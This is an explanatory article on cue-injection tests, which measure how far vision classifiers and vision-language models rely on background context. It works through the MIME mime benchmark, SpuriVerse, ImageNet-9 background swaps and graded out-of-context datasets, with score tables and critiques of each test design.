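# Cue-injection tests: adding helpful or misleading context to images and video to see what a model relies on

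## What a cue-injection test is

A cue-injection test measures how much a vision model relies on surroundings to identify an object or action. The tester keeps the object or action the same, changes what is around it, and asks the same question each time. If accuracy rises when the surroundings suggest the right answer and falls when they suggest a wrong one, the model relies at least partly on them. Researchers run these tests on classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text.

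One item from *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows the design. An animated man mimes a basketball shot against a blank background, on a basketball court and in a living room. In all three versions, the question is what action he is miming, and the correct answer is a basketball shot.

Accuracy on the blank background shows how well the model recognises the movement by itself, because the movement is the only cue. The court fits the movement, so any gain over the blank version comes from the setting. The living room does not support the correct answer and may suggest another, so a drop in accuracy from the blank version means the model gave weight to an irrelevant setting.

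Now imagine two extreme models. One recognises the movement and ignores the place; the other recognises the place and ignores the movement.

| Background | Model that uses only the movement | Model that uses only the place |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | right | a guess |
| Basketball court | right | right |
| Living room | right | wrong |

Ordinary test footage matches the middle row, because real videos of basketball shots nearly always show a court. Both models score full marks on these videos, so testing with more of them won't reveal the difference. Actual models fall between these extremes. The VLMs that Cho and colleagues tested did far better with a fitting background than with a blank one, while people did about equally well in all three conditions.

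The target is the object or action that the question is about, here the mimed shot. A context cue is anything outside the target that suggests an answer, such as a background, a nearby object, a written word or a mark. The court is an aligned cue, because it suggests the correct answer. The living room is a mismatched cue, because it does not fit the correct answer, though it does not suggest any other answer in particular. A mismatched cue that suggests a particular wrong answer is a misleading cue. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) gives the example of a person playing the violin on a baseball field, whom a model may label as playing baseball. With a misleading cue, the tester can count how often the model chooses the answer that the cue suggests, which is called cue following. The neutral version of the item, in which the cue is absent or uninformative, is the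 baseline.

### How the correlation gets in, and why testing misses it

Models learn from examples of the world as people happen to film it. Zhou and colleagues point out that skiing always occurs on snow. A network learning to label skiing clips can lower its error by using either the skier's posture or the white ground, and nothing in the clips favours the posture. Snow is then spurious context, meaning that it correlates with the answer in the data but does not determine it. Snow also appears when people are doing other things, such as shovelling it or falling over in it.

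A decision rule such as "white ground means skiing" is a shortcut. It works on familiar data because of a correlation and fails when the correlation breaks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy task, training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned the location rule.

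The new pictures in that story had the old layout, which matters because most testing works the same way. Researchers usually split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not against a shortcut, because any correlation in the collection ends up in both parts. A larger collection does not help much if cows stand on grass in all of it.

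Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how well the surroundings predict the action in UCF-101, a standard collection of 13,320 videos showing 101 kinds of action. They took a network trained to recognise places and, without changing it, fitted a simple classifier to map its output to action labels. This got 59.7% of the actions right, compared with 1% for guessing. An action-recognition model could therefore reach about 60% on UCF-101 with features that nobody designed for recognising actions. The figure probably overstates slightly how much the background reveals, because the place network received frames with the people still in them. A stricter measure uses a background-only version, which is the item with the target removed.

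A background misleads a model more when it is typical of a particular action. Zhou and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches images to short texts, on videos in which a person performing one action appears against the background of another. When the background came from videos of weather forecasts, CLIP labelled 89% of the videos "presenting weather forecast" and less than 4% with the person's real action. When the background came from videos of clarinet playing, which can happen almost anywhere, CLIP never chose the background's action, but it chose the person's real action in only about 11% of the videos. A model can therefore get an item wrong without following the cue, which is one reason to record both accuracy and cue following.

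### Changing one thing at a time

A cue-injection test uses counterfactuals, which here means copies of an item with one thing changed. If the model's answer changes too, the tester can attribute that to the edit.

The obvious alternative to a cue-injection test is to collect photographs of cows on pasture and cows on beaches and compare a model's accuracy on the two sets. Accuracy will probably be lower on the beach photographs. But those also show different cows, in other poses, further from the camera and in harsher light, and any of these differences could account for the drop. The comparison is still useful as a warning, and it uses real pictures rather than edited ones, but it can't show what caused the errors.

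Computer graphics give the tightest control. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) uses synthetic videos that show each action in an autumn park, a grey urban plaza and a bright stadium, with most other scene settings fixed. The scene hardly affected accuracy on jogging and cartwheels, but it greatly affected accuracy on golf and celebrating. In the autumn park, the models tended to give one of a few answers, including golf, whatever the figure was doing. Since the movement was the same in each scene, the scene is the natural explanation. However, each scene also had its own colour palette, so the design cannot separate the effect of a park from the effect of orange and brown.

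A tester who works with photographs has to edit them, and editing tools often change more than the tester asked for. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check for this. In one example, an image editor replaces the seagulls in a photograph with pigeons. Software then aligns the two pictures, maps where they differ, and tests whether the differences lie mainly within the outline of the birds. A cue-injection test changes the background instead, so the tester has to check that the target stayed the same, because an edit that also blurs the target will lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to context.

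### Origins

Psychologists used this design on people before it was used on models. In the early 1970s, Irving Biederman and colleagues showed people photographs of scenes very briefly and asked which of four objects had been at a marked position. Some photographs were intact. The researchers had cut the others into six sections and rearranged five, leaving the section with the object in place. People did better with the intact scenes, and the researchers concluded that a coherent scene helps people identify what is in it. But the experiment broke the one-change rule. Henderson (1992), in *Object Identification in Context*, objected that jumbling a picture also breaks up its contours, so the jumbled scenes may simply have been worse pictures.

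An experiment that Stephen Palmer published in 1975 comes closer to the modern form. Students looked at a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then had to identify a separate object. A classroom handout from ShortcutsTV (2017), a secondary source, gives the results: 83% correct when the object suited the scene (a loaf), which is an aligned cue; 63% with no scene, the neutral version; 49% when the object did not suit the scene (a drum), a mismatched cue; and 40% when it did not suit the scene but resembled something that would (a mailbox shaped like a loaf), a misleading cue. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, note that later researchers criticised the early line-drawing experiments and had difficulty replicating their effect.

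In machine learning, the same worry had several names until Geirhos and colleagues grouped the cases under the term "shortcut learning". Their examples include networks that missed cows on beaches, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. They also describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, which surprised researchers because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and could no longer do the task once the experimenters controlled for smell.

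### Large vision-language models

VLMs learn from enormous and varied data and have no fixed list of labels to exploit, so context cues might matter less for them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this. Its benchmark, SpuriVerse, is a good example of how to find context cues without guessing at them in advance.

The researchers started with the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, got wrong out of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a misleading feature of the image could explain. It picked 1,717, and human annotators accepted 194 of those. In a typical case, the model mistakes a person walking with ski poles for someone skiing. For each case, a language model then wrote two short scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the suspected cue and one without, and an image generator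 made ten pictures from each. The researchers kept a case only if at least one of three VLMs scored 30 or more percentage points lower on the pictures with the cue than on those without it. 124 cases passed, and together with the ten cue pictures for each, they make 1,364 questions.

Of the 194 cases, 70 failed the last step. A person had looked at each picture and agreed that the cue explained the error, but the experiment did not confirm it. Perhaps some of the generated pictures were too easy, but this is still a high failure rate for explanations that looked convincing, and a good reason to vary the cue instead of reasoning about it.

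Yang and colleagues then tested 15 VLMs. On the 124 original images, the best model scored 35.0%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On the generated images with the cue, the best score was 50.45%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between about 68% and 85%.

Some of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked the original images because GPT-4o had failed on them, so its score of 17% is unsurprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are more informative because it played no part in the selection. It scored about 26% on the original images and 41% on the generated ones, compared with 77% on ordinary questions. A better comparison would use the cue-free pictures for the same questions, but the main results leave those out. Even the cue-free pictures are not strict counterfactuals, because the generator drew each one afresh from a description,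 so everything else in the scene could change along with the cue. Yang and colleagues list the reliance on GPT-4o's errors and on two annotators as limitations. A search that starts from errors also misses every case in which context led a model to the right answer, a limitation they do not list, and such cases may well be more common.

Stronger models have since replaced the fifteen, but scale alone does not seem to fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared two sizes of the VLM InternVL3 on their videos with swapped backgrounds. The larger one, with roughly ten times the parameters, recognised the person's action more often (45.7% against 40.3%) but named the background's action about as often (48.4% against 48.8%). *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 vision-language models, a term it uses more broadly to include CLIP and its relatives. Where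 only size varied, larger models scored 2.6% higher on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but 4.2% lower on the worst-scoring group of images in UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with misleading backgrounds and objects. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such errors in models as recent as Qwen3.5-9B and presents a training method that reduces them.

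### Context is also evidence

Training a model to ignore everything but the target can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Zhou and colleagues trained a video classifier on people cut out from their backgrounds. On videos with swapped backgrounds, it named the background's action only 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary classifier, but accuracy on normal videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a VLM on their generated images. Its score on original images with unfamiliar cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its score on ordinary questions dropped from 81.2% to 67.2%. The model may have partly learned a new shortcut, which is to avoid whatever answer the scene suggests.

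People also use context, and they recognise objects faster in places where they expect them, although Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people's answers much less than a network's. Using context is reasonable. A blurred brown shape on a kitchen counter is far more likely to be a loaf than a mailbox, so "loaf" is a sensible answer even if it is occasionally wrong. Sensitivity to context becomes a fault when the context overrides a clearly visible target, or when the model has to work in places where the old correlation no longer holds. A drop in accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these faults from sensible use of context.

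## A complete test on mimed actions

The mimed basketball shot comes from MIME (Mime Identification Multimodal Evaluation), a benchmark by Cho and colleagues. It has a neutral, an aligned and a mismatched version of every clip, with human scores for all of them. Mime suits this kind of test well because a clip of someone swinging an invisible bat contains no bat or ballpark, so the tester can start from movement alone and add scenery.

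### Making the clips

Cho and colleagues started with 75 actions that normally involve an object or a place, such as playing the violin or swimming. They left out waving and thumbs-up, which need neither. Two actors, only one of them a professional, mimed each action in three takes on a motion-capture stage, where cameras tracked markers on their bodies and fingers. The recordings contain only the movement of a skeleton, so graphics software can apply them to any character and show it from any angle.

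Three of the researchers then watched the rendered clips without seeing the names of the actions. They kept a clip only if at least two of them gave it the same label, which left 86 clips of 47 different actions.

A rule like this is necessary because some actions look much alike without the object. In *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?* (2026), 18 people watched first-person clips, some without the object cues, and chose among ten verbs. Hand motion was enough for them to identify stirring and washing, but not taking, putting down or pouring in, even though they had been told what the object was. A mime of pouring might therefore be impossible to identify on a blank background, and a model should not be faulted for missing it. The rule does, however, limit MIME to movements distinctive enough to name.

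The software renders the figure on a transparent background, so the researchers can lay the same frames over any picture. Each clip comes in ten versions, for a total of 860 items. Six versions have a blank background: a man in casual clothes from four camera angles, a woman, and a figure in a science-fiction spacesuit. The other four show the man and the spacesuit figure, each against an aligned background and a mismatched one. The backgrounds are photographs from Wikimedia with open space in the middle. In a few of them the figure looks too large for the room, though people still recognised the action.

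With this method, changing the background cannot damage the target. Real footage would have looked more natural, but when the researchers tried to remove objects and replace backgrounds frame by frame in ordinary videos, the results were inconsistent. They also asked video generators, including OpenAI's Sora, for clips of people miming, but the clips kept including the object. One prompt removed the fencing equipment, but the result looked like a dance.

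### Asking the questions

Each model answered in two formats. In multiple choice, it picked one of four options. Software excluded the ten MIME labels closest in meaning to the right answer, and the three wrong options were drawn at random from the rest. In free-form, the model wrote a phrase of under five words. Software converted the phrase and the correct label into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and marked the answer correct if the two lists were similar enough. Cho and colleagues chose the similarity threshold by judgement and acknowledge some scoring errors. For example, the software accepts "baseball swing" for a baseball pitch but rejects "pulling" for dragging.

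Sixty people from an engineering school at the University of Southern California took the same test. Each person watched 43 clips, all in the same one of the ten versions, so nobody saw the same movement against two backgrounds. Each item was answered by three people. Participants typed an answer to each clip before seeing its four options. The options on earlier clips could have given them ideas for later ones, and typed answers improved from about 88% correct on the first clip to about 93% on the rest. This improvement is small compared with the gap between people and models.

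### The scores

The table gives multiple-choice accuracy, in per cent, for the man in casual clothes. Help is how much an aligned background raises accuracy compared with the blank version, harm is how much a mismatched background lowers it, and swing is the sum of the two.

| | Blank | Aligned | Mismatched | Help | Harm | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3 | 68.6 | 37.2 | 16.3 | 15.1 | 31.4 |
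| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 24.4 | 4.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 39.5 | 68.6 | 32.6 | 29.1 | 6.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 34.9 | 61.6 | 27.9 | 26.7 | 7.0 | 33.7 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 31.4 | 57.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 | 9.3 | 34.9 |
| Phi 3.5 | 29.1 | 73.3 | 31.4 | 44.2 | −2.3 | 41.9 |
| People | 99.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | −1.1 | 0.4 | −0.7 |

People already score close to 100%, so an aligned background can barely help them. Every model gained at least 16 points with aligned backgrounds and lost at most about 15 with mismatched ones. Phi 3.5 got two more of the 86 clips right with a mismatched background than with none.

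The design of the test would produce much of this pattern anyway, so the results alone don't show that these models use scenery when it helps and mostly disregard it when it doesn't.

Guessing among four options gives 25%. Phi 3.5 scores 29% on blank backgrounds, so its score can fall about four points before reaching the guessing rate, but can rise 71. The six models average 38% on blank backgrounds, which is 13 points above guessing and 62 below full marks. Aligned backgrounds raised that average by 28 of the 62 possible points, and mismatched ones lowered it by 7 of the 13, so help and harm are about equal as a share of the room available.

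One of the study's side experiments supports this. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini three worked examples before the test, its score on blank backgrounds rose from 41.9% to 74.4%. Mismatched backgrounds then lowered its score by 22.1 points, compared with 4.7 without the examples. The backgrounds were the same in both cases, but with the examples the model had a higher score to fall from.

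The wrong options also make it easier to answer from an aligned background alone. They are random, and similar actions have been removed, so the background will usually fit only the right answer. In the paper's printed example, the alternatives to a basketball shot are playing the harp, using a phone and playing the guitar, so a model that sees a basketball court can pick the right answer without looking at the figure.

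A mismatched background seldom has the opposite effect, because the action it suggests is rarely among the answer options. The three wrong options come from the 36 labels left after the software removes ten of the other 46, so a suggested action that was not removed has a one in twelve chance of appearing. Many backgrounds may not suggest any action in MIME. Most mismatched backgrounds therefore don't point to a wrong option, and the multiple-choice format cannot measure cue following. A tester who wants to measure it should include the action the background suggests among the options.

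### Without the options

The free-form format has no answer options, which rules out answering by elimination. These are the accuracies for the same figure, again in per cent.

| | Blank | Aligned | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.8 | 51.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11.6 | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 5.8 | 38.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 2.3 | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 2.3 | 26.7 | 2.3 |
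| Phi 3.5 | 2.3 | 27.9 | 8.1 |
| People | 89.5 | 89.2 | 93.4 |

Aligned backgrounds still help by 24 to 33 points in the free-form test, so elimination can't be the whole explanation. It may explain much of the benefit for Phi 3.5, which falls from 44 points to 26. The free-form instructions also told the models to think only about the action and, unlike the multiple-choice instructions, warned them that relevant backgrounds and objects might be missing, but the models still relied on the scenery.

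The lenient scoring probably inflates these gains somewhat. If "baseball swing" counts for a baseball pitch, "playing basketball" may well count for a basketball shot, so a model could get credit by naming the sport that goes with the court.

Mismatched backgrounds can lower free-form scores even less than multiple-choice scores, since four of the six models score below 6% on blank backgrounds. Cho and colleagues remark that mismatched backgrounds hurt the open-weight models (here Qwen, InternVL and Phi, whose weights anyone can download) less than the other two. The free-form scores fit that remark, but only because the open-weight models started near zero. In multiple choice, GPT-4o Mini lost less than three of the four open-weight models.

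### Which differences are larger than the noise

With 86 clips, each clip is worth 1.2 points, and the standard error of a single score is about 5 points. The actual uncertainty is probably a little larger, because many clips show the same kind of action, and a model that misses one archery mime is likely to miss another.

The versions with blank backgrounds show roughly how much scores vary when the scenery plays no part. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B scored 39.5% with the camera in front of the figure and 50.0% with the camera behind it. Replacing the man with a woman changed two models' scores by 5.8 points, in opposite directions. The spacesuit lowered Gemini's score by 8 points and raised Phi's by 15.

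Given that, a harm of 5 to 9 points for a single model means little. When the spacesuit figure replaces the man, the help from aligned backgrounds stays between 28 and 34 points for all six models, but their order by harm changes. InternVL 2.5, which had lost 9 points to mismatched backgrounds, now gains 5 from them, and Phi 3.5 loses 8. The finding that aligned backgrounds help is solid, but the results don't support ranking the models by harm. Every model was tested on the same clips in every version, so a clip-by-clip comparison would be more precise, but the paper gives only totals.

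### What Gemini wrote about the clips

In the free-form format, Cho and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash describe each movement before naming the action, and they sorted the results by hand. On blank backgrounds, 74 of the 86 answers missed the intended action. In 60 of these, the description of the movement was wrong or only partly right. In 11, Gemini described the movement correctly but named the wrong action. For example, it described a baseball pitch and called it bowling. The other three answers were reasonable alternatives, such as "falling down" for a backstroke that the actor mimed lying on his back.

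With an aligned background, 43% of those failures (32 clips) became correct answers. Some of the descriptions suggest how the scenery helped. Gemini described a dart-throwing mime in front of one such background as someone "holding an imaginary dart", which already contains the answer.

When the background was mismatched, irrelevant scenery confused the predictions for 21 clips, or 24% of the total. In one of these clips, a person mimed climbing in a concert hall. Gemini's output described a formal posture and sweeping, expressive arm movements, and identified the action as conducting an orchestra. The hall seems to have affected the description of the movement as well as the final label. Testers who ask a model for its reasons should therefore not treat its description as an independent record of what it saw.

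The two percentages have different bases. As a share of all 86 clips, aligned backgrounds rescued 37% and mismatched backgrounds confused 24%, a much smaller imbalance than the accuracy scores suggest. By the hand count, failures rose only from 74 to 75 when the mismatched background replaced the blank one. Most of the confused answers would have been wrong anyway, and the background only changed which wrong answer Gemini gave. The automatic scorer shows a larger loss, from 22.1% correct to 11.6%, so the size of the harm is unclear. By either measure, accuracy doesn't capture much of a mismatched background's influence on a weak model.

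### Attempts to raise the scores

In multiple choice with blank backgrounds, step-by-step reasoning raised Phi 3.5's accuracy from 29.1% to 41.9% but lowered InternVL 2.5's from 31.4% to 25.6%. With step-by-step reasoning, mismatched backgrounds also reduced Phi's accuracy by 17.5 points, though oddly they had not hurt it without such reasoning.

Worked examples helped more, at least for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers showed it and Gemini three mimed actions with the right answers (a soccer shot, fishing and playing the violin) before testing them on the rest. In multiple choice, Gemini's score on blank backgrounds rose by about 5 points and GPT-4o Mini's rose by 32. But in the free-form test, both models scored slightly lower on blank backgrounds than they had without examples. If the examples had taught GPT-4o Mini to read movements, its free-form score should have risen too, so they may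 have taught it how to use the answer options instead.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) did not help. Cho and colleagues trained the image-processing part of three open-weight models on 36 clips at a time and tested the models on other clips. Multiple-choice scores on the standard blank version fell by about 3 points, and free-form scores fell to zero. They consider this inconclusive because a model can easily memorise so few clips without learning anything general.

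### The comparison with real footage

A low score on mimes could mean that a model doesn't know the actions. To check this, Cho and colleagues collected 47 ordinary videos, one for each kind of action, with real people, props and places. They report that the six models scored between 93.5% and 100% on these videos in multiple choice, and between 67.4% and 95.7% in free form. People scored 77.2% in free form, below four of the models, because they wrote more detailed answers that the scorer failed to match.

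So the models can recognize the actions and handle the question format. But the real videos can't show how much of the remaining difference is due to scenery, because they also contain barbells, sports clothes and real human bodies, and the models may have seen some of the videos in training. Even with an aligned background, the models score 20 to 41 points lower on the mimes than on the real footage. The missing props and the animated figure probably each account for part of that gap.

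### What the design leaves out

MIME has no background-only version in its main results or appendices. This is its most serious gap, but testers could easily fill it by showing each model the photograph of the basketball court without the figure, with the same question and options. If GPT-4o Mini got 60% right from the photographs alone, its 66.3% with the figure present would be very weak evidence that it had looked at the movement. If it got 40%, it would have to be using the movement and the scenery together to reach 66.3%.

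A figure is also easier to pick out against the blank background than in front of a photographed living room with sofas and lamps. Some of the measured harm may come from this clutter rather than from the meaning of the scene. A photograph of a place where almost anything could happen would be a fairer neutral version. The swing is less open to this objection because it compares one photograph with another. It is between 29 and 42 points for all six models.

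Cho and colleagues name the lack of photorealism as the main limitation. They answer that people recognise the animated mimes easily, so a model with a robust grasp of human gestures should too. That is a reasonable standard for models, but it doesn't address the mismatch between the animated figure and the real photographs behind it. A model trained mostly on real images will have seen more scenes like the backgrounds than figures like the mime, so it may rely on the background more than it would with a filmed actor. *MimeQA*, a benchmark of questions about roughly eight hours of mime clips from YouTube, uses real performers, but the scenery behind them is harder to swap.

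### Removing all the scenery

A point-light display removes more context than a blank background does. It shows a moving person as a few dots at the joints, with no body surface, clothes, objects or place. For *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues made 228 such clips from motion-capture recordings, 158 of one person and 70 of two people interacting. Each question had three options, so random guessing would give about 33.3% accuracy.

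Two human raters got 93.3% right on the clips of one person. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 29.1% and 41.1% when they had to name the action. Kadambi and colleagues write that all the models performed above chance, but in their own results Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below chance on this task. They also suggest that a second person in the clip gives the models useful context. The evidence for this is weak, since average accuracy across all the measures was 37.1% with two people and 36.1% with one.

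The low scores are consistent with those on MIME's blank backgrounds, but the models saw only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each clip, each 128 pixels square. At ordinary video speeds that is about a third of a second, which may be too short to tell a march from a walk. If the human raters watched whole clips, the comparison was unfair to the models. The researchers also had the models describe the clips in their own words, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the descriptions, including its own.

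A point-light test has no aligned or mismatched version, so it measures only whether a model can see a body in the dots and how well it reads movement without context. The related *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) shows that an early Gemini 2.0 model mistook a single frame of dots for a constellation. Later versions recognised a body, but tilting the picture by 20 degrees disrupted every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

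### Newer models

The models in the MIME study date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appears to be no published run with models from 2026. The scores above therefore don't show how well current systems recognise mimes. The nearest recent evidence is *The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (2025), which tests models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 96 signs from the Sign Language of the Netherlands, many of which resemble what they mean. In its error analysis, models fail to connect the mimed handling of an object with the object's name, and favour static hand shapes over movements. This suggests that the weakness persists, though the study does not vary the scenery.

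Cho and colleagues released their clips and code, so anyone with access to a current model could repeat the test. Because newer models may have trained on those clips, a careful tester would render the same movements with new characters and backgrounds.

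## Making the altered still images

Unlike the animated figures in MIME, an object in a photograph can't simply be laid over a new background. To change its surroundings, a tester can cut the object out and paste it elsewhere, have a generative model repaint part of the picture, arrange the scene by hand and photograph it twice, or build the whole scene in 3D software. A tester can also sort existing photographs or change the question, without editing any images. All of these methods can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to context, so a good test needs controls for the method as well as the cue.

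### Cutting and pasting

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested networks that are now outdated, but its controls are still worth copying. The researchers sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish) to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. An outline-finding program cut out each object. For the test images, the researchers then checked the cutouts by hand and discarded those that missed the object or kept much of its old background.

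In the Mixed-Same set, each object sits on a background from another photograph of its own class, so the background is an aligned cue. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class, so it carries no information about the answer. In Mixed-Next, it comes from the next class on a fixed list, so all objects of one class get backgrounds from the same wrong class. A tester can then measure how often a model follows this misleading cue.

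Other sets separate the object from the background. Only-FG shows the object on black. Three background-only sets hide the object under a black rectangle (Only-BG-B), under copies of a strip of the surrounding scenery (Only-BG-T), or by blackening only the area inside its outline (No-FG). The backgrounds in the Mixed sets all come from Only-BG-T, so the original object isn't visible behind the new one.

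The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two networks, one trained on the ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs and the other on Mixed-Rand images. Random guessing gives 11.1%.

| Test set | Object | Background | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | untouched | untouched | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| Mixed-Same | pasted | same class | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Mixed-Rand | pasted | random class | 53.6 | 71.5 |
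| Mixed-Next | pasted | next class | 48.8 | 71.1 |
| Only-FG | pasted | black | 63.2 | 74.9 |
| Only-BG-T | hidden by scenery | untouched | 40.5 | 14.6 |
| Only-BG-B | hidden by a black box | untouched | 32.9 | 15.3 |
| No-FG | black silhouette | untouched | 42.2 | 26.7 |

Xiao and colleagues define the background gap as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The gap was 20 points for the network trained on ordinary photographs and between 6 and 14 points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet. The researchers tried to explain this difference but could not. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only about 2 points, and training on more images hardly changed it.

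### Why both sides of the comparison are pasted

Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would overstate the effect of the background's class. One of the ImageNet-trained networks, a ResNet-50, scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Of the 20-point drop from the originals to Mixed-Rand, 14 points were lost even when the background suited the class, and only 6 depended on which class the background came from.

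Pasting leaves rough edges and scraps of the old scenery around the object, and the new background has a patch of copied strips in it. Both Mixed sets have these faults, so their effects cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. The subtraction may remove a little too much, because "insect" covers both butterflies and beetles, and a background that suits one may not suit the other. Some of the 14 points could therefore be a real effect of context. I would still trust the 6-point figure much more than the 20-point one.

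The same problem affects another number in the paper. Xiao and colleagues estimate that their network needs the background for about 35% of images, because it gets those images right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand. The estimate doesn't correct for pasting, so 35% is probably too high.

### Backgrounds chosen to do harm

The background gap is an average over random backgrounds. The researchers also tested the worst case and found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network name the background's class. A few backgrounds each caused this error for many objects. The most effective insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects.

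An object counts toward the 87.5% if even one of the available backgrounds misleads the network, so the figure rises as more backgrounds are tried. In unaltered photographs, the background misled the network only about 3% of the time. The 87.5% figure is relevant if someone may choose the background to fool the model, but it is a poor guide to how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

### Testing the test

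The right-hand column of the table is a check on ImageNet-9 itself. Backgrounds in Mixed-Rand images don't help a network classify the object, so training on these images gives it no reason to rely on them. If the sets work as intended, this network will fail when shown only backgrounds and do equally well whatever is behind the object.

The retrained network scored about 15% on the two background-only sets that hide the outline, barely above guessing, and between 71.1% and 71.5% on all three Mixed sets. The near-identical Mixed scores matter more because they show that Mixed-Rand images are no harder than Mixed-Same images for a network that ignores the background, so worse pictures can't explain the ordinary network's 20-point gap. On Mixed-Rand, the retrained network beat the ordinary one by 17.3 points according to the paper's text, or 18 according to its full results.

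However, it did about 13 points worse on ordinary photographs. Most of that loss seems to come from training on pasted pictures, and only about 2 points from losing the background as a clue. A network trained on Mixed-Same images, which could use backgrounds, scored only 75.0% on ordinary photographs, against 73.2% for the one trained on Mixed-Rand. Learning from altered images may also have hurt the video classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained on cut-out people.

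### Mismatch by degrees

Mixed-Rand does not separate images by how unusual the background is, so a dog in a wolf's forest and a dog on a coral reef fall into the same category. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built a graded version called ImageNet-OOC1k. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used a model to fill the holes under human supervision, and collected 12,321 object cutouts from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted objects onto 260 of the scenes, producing 953,862 images.

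Each empty scene keeps the class of the object that used to be in it, so the distance between an object and a background is really a distance between two classes. The last layer of a trained classifier holds a list of numbers, or vector, for every class, and classes that look alike to the classifier have vectors that point in similar directions. For classes i and j with vectors uᵢ and uⱼ, the distance is

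d(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues calculated this for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked the classes for each scene from nearest to farthest.

All 35 models tested became less accurate as distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 farthest ranks than for the 25 nearest, with a mean drop of 14.5. Both groups are pasted images, so, as with the background gap, pasting alone can't explain the drop. The models were image classifiers plus one version of CLIP, and none was a VLM that answers in text.

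Accuracy fell with distance on average, but on 76 of the 260 backgrounds it tended to rise, strongly so on 25 of them. Natural scenes produced most of the steep declines, while rises were more common in places such as rooms and roads. The researchers suggest that people's surroundings contain such varied things that few objects look out of place there, but they have not tested this. A tester who uses only a handful of backgrounds could easily find the opposite of the average trend, and should report results for each background separately.

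The result also depends heavily on how distance is measured. Distances from three other image networks, after some training on ImageNet labels, gave a similar decline of 12 points. But when the researchers ranked classes by how alike their photographs look, or by how close they are in WordNet (a dictionary that arranges words in a tree), accuracy fell and then rose again. The same happened in most models with distances between class names in CLIP's text encoder.

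Harm therefore increases with a background's distance as image classifiers measure it, but stranger backgrounds don't always do more harm. This may sound circular, since eight of the 35 models had helped to define the distance, but the 21 models from unrelated families also declined, by 13.3 points on average compared with 15.4 for those eight. Nobody has yet compared the scale with human judgements of what is out of place, so a tester who picks absurd backgrounds by eye may well miss the most harmful ones.

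### Seen but not reported

A model that gives a wrong answer on a pasted image may still have detected the object. Several of the 35 models are Vision Transformers, which divide an image into small squares, or patches, and usually combine the evidence into one summary vector that determines the answer. Bersch and colleagues checked which class each patch favoured in one such model. In some errors, which they call "found-but-lost", many patches favoured the right object but the model still gave another answer.

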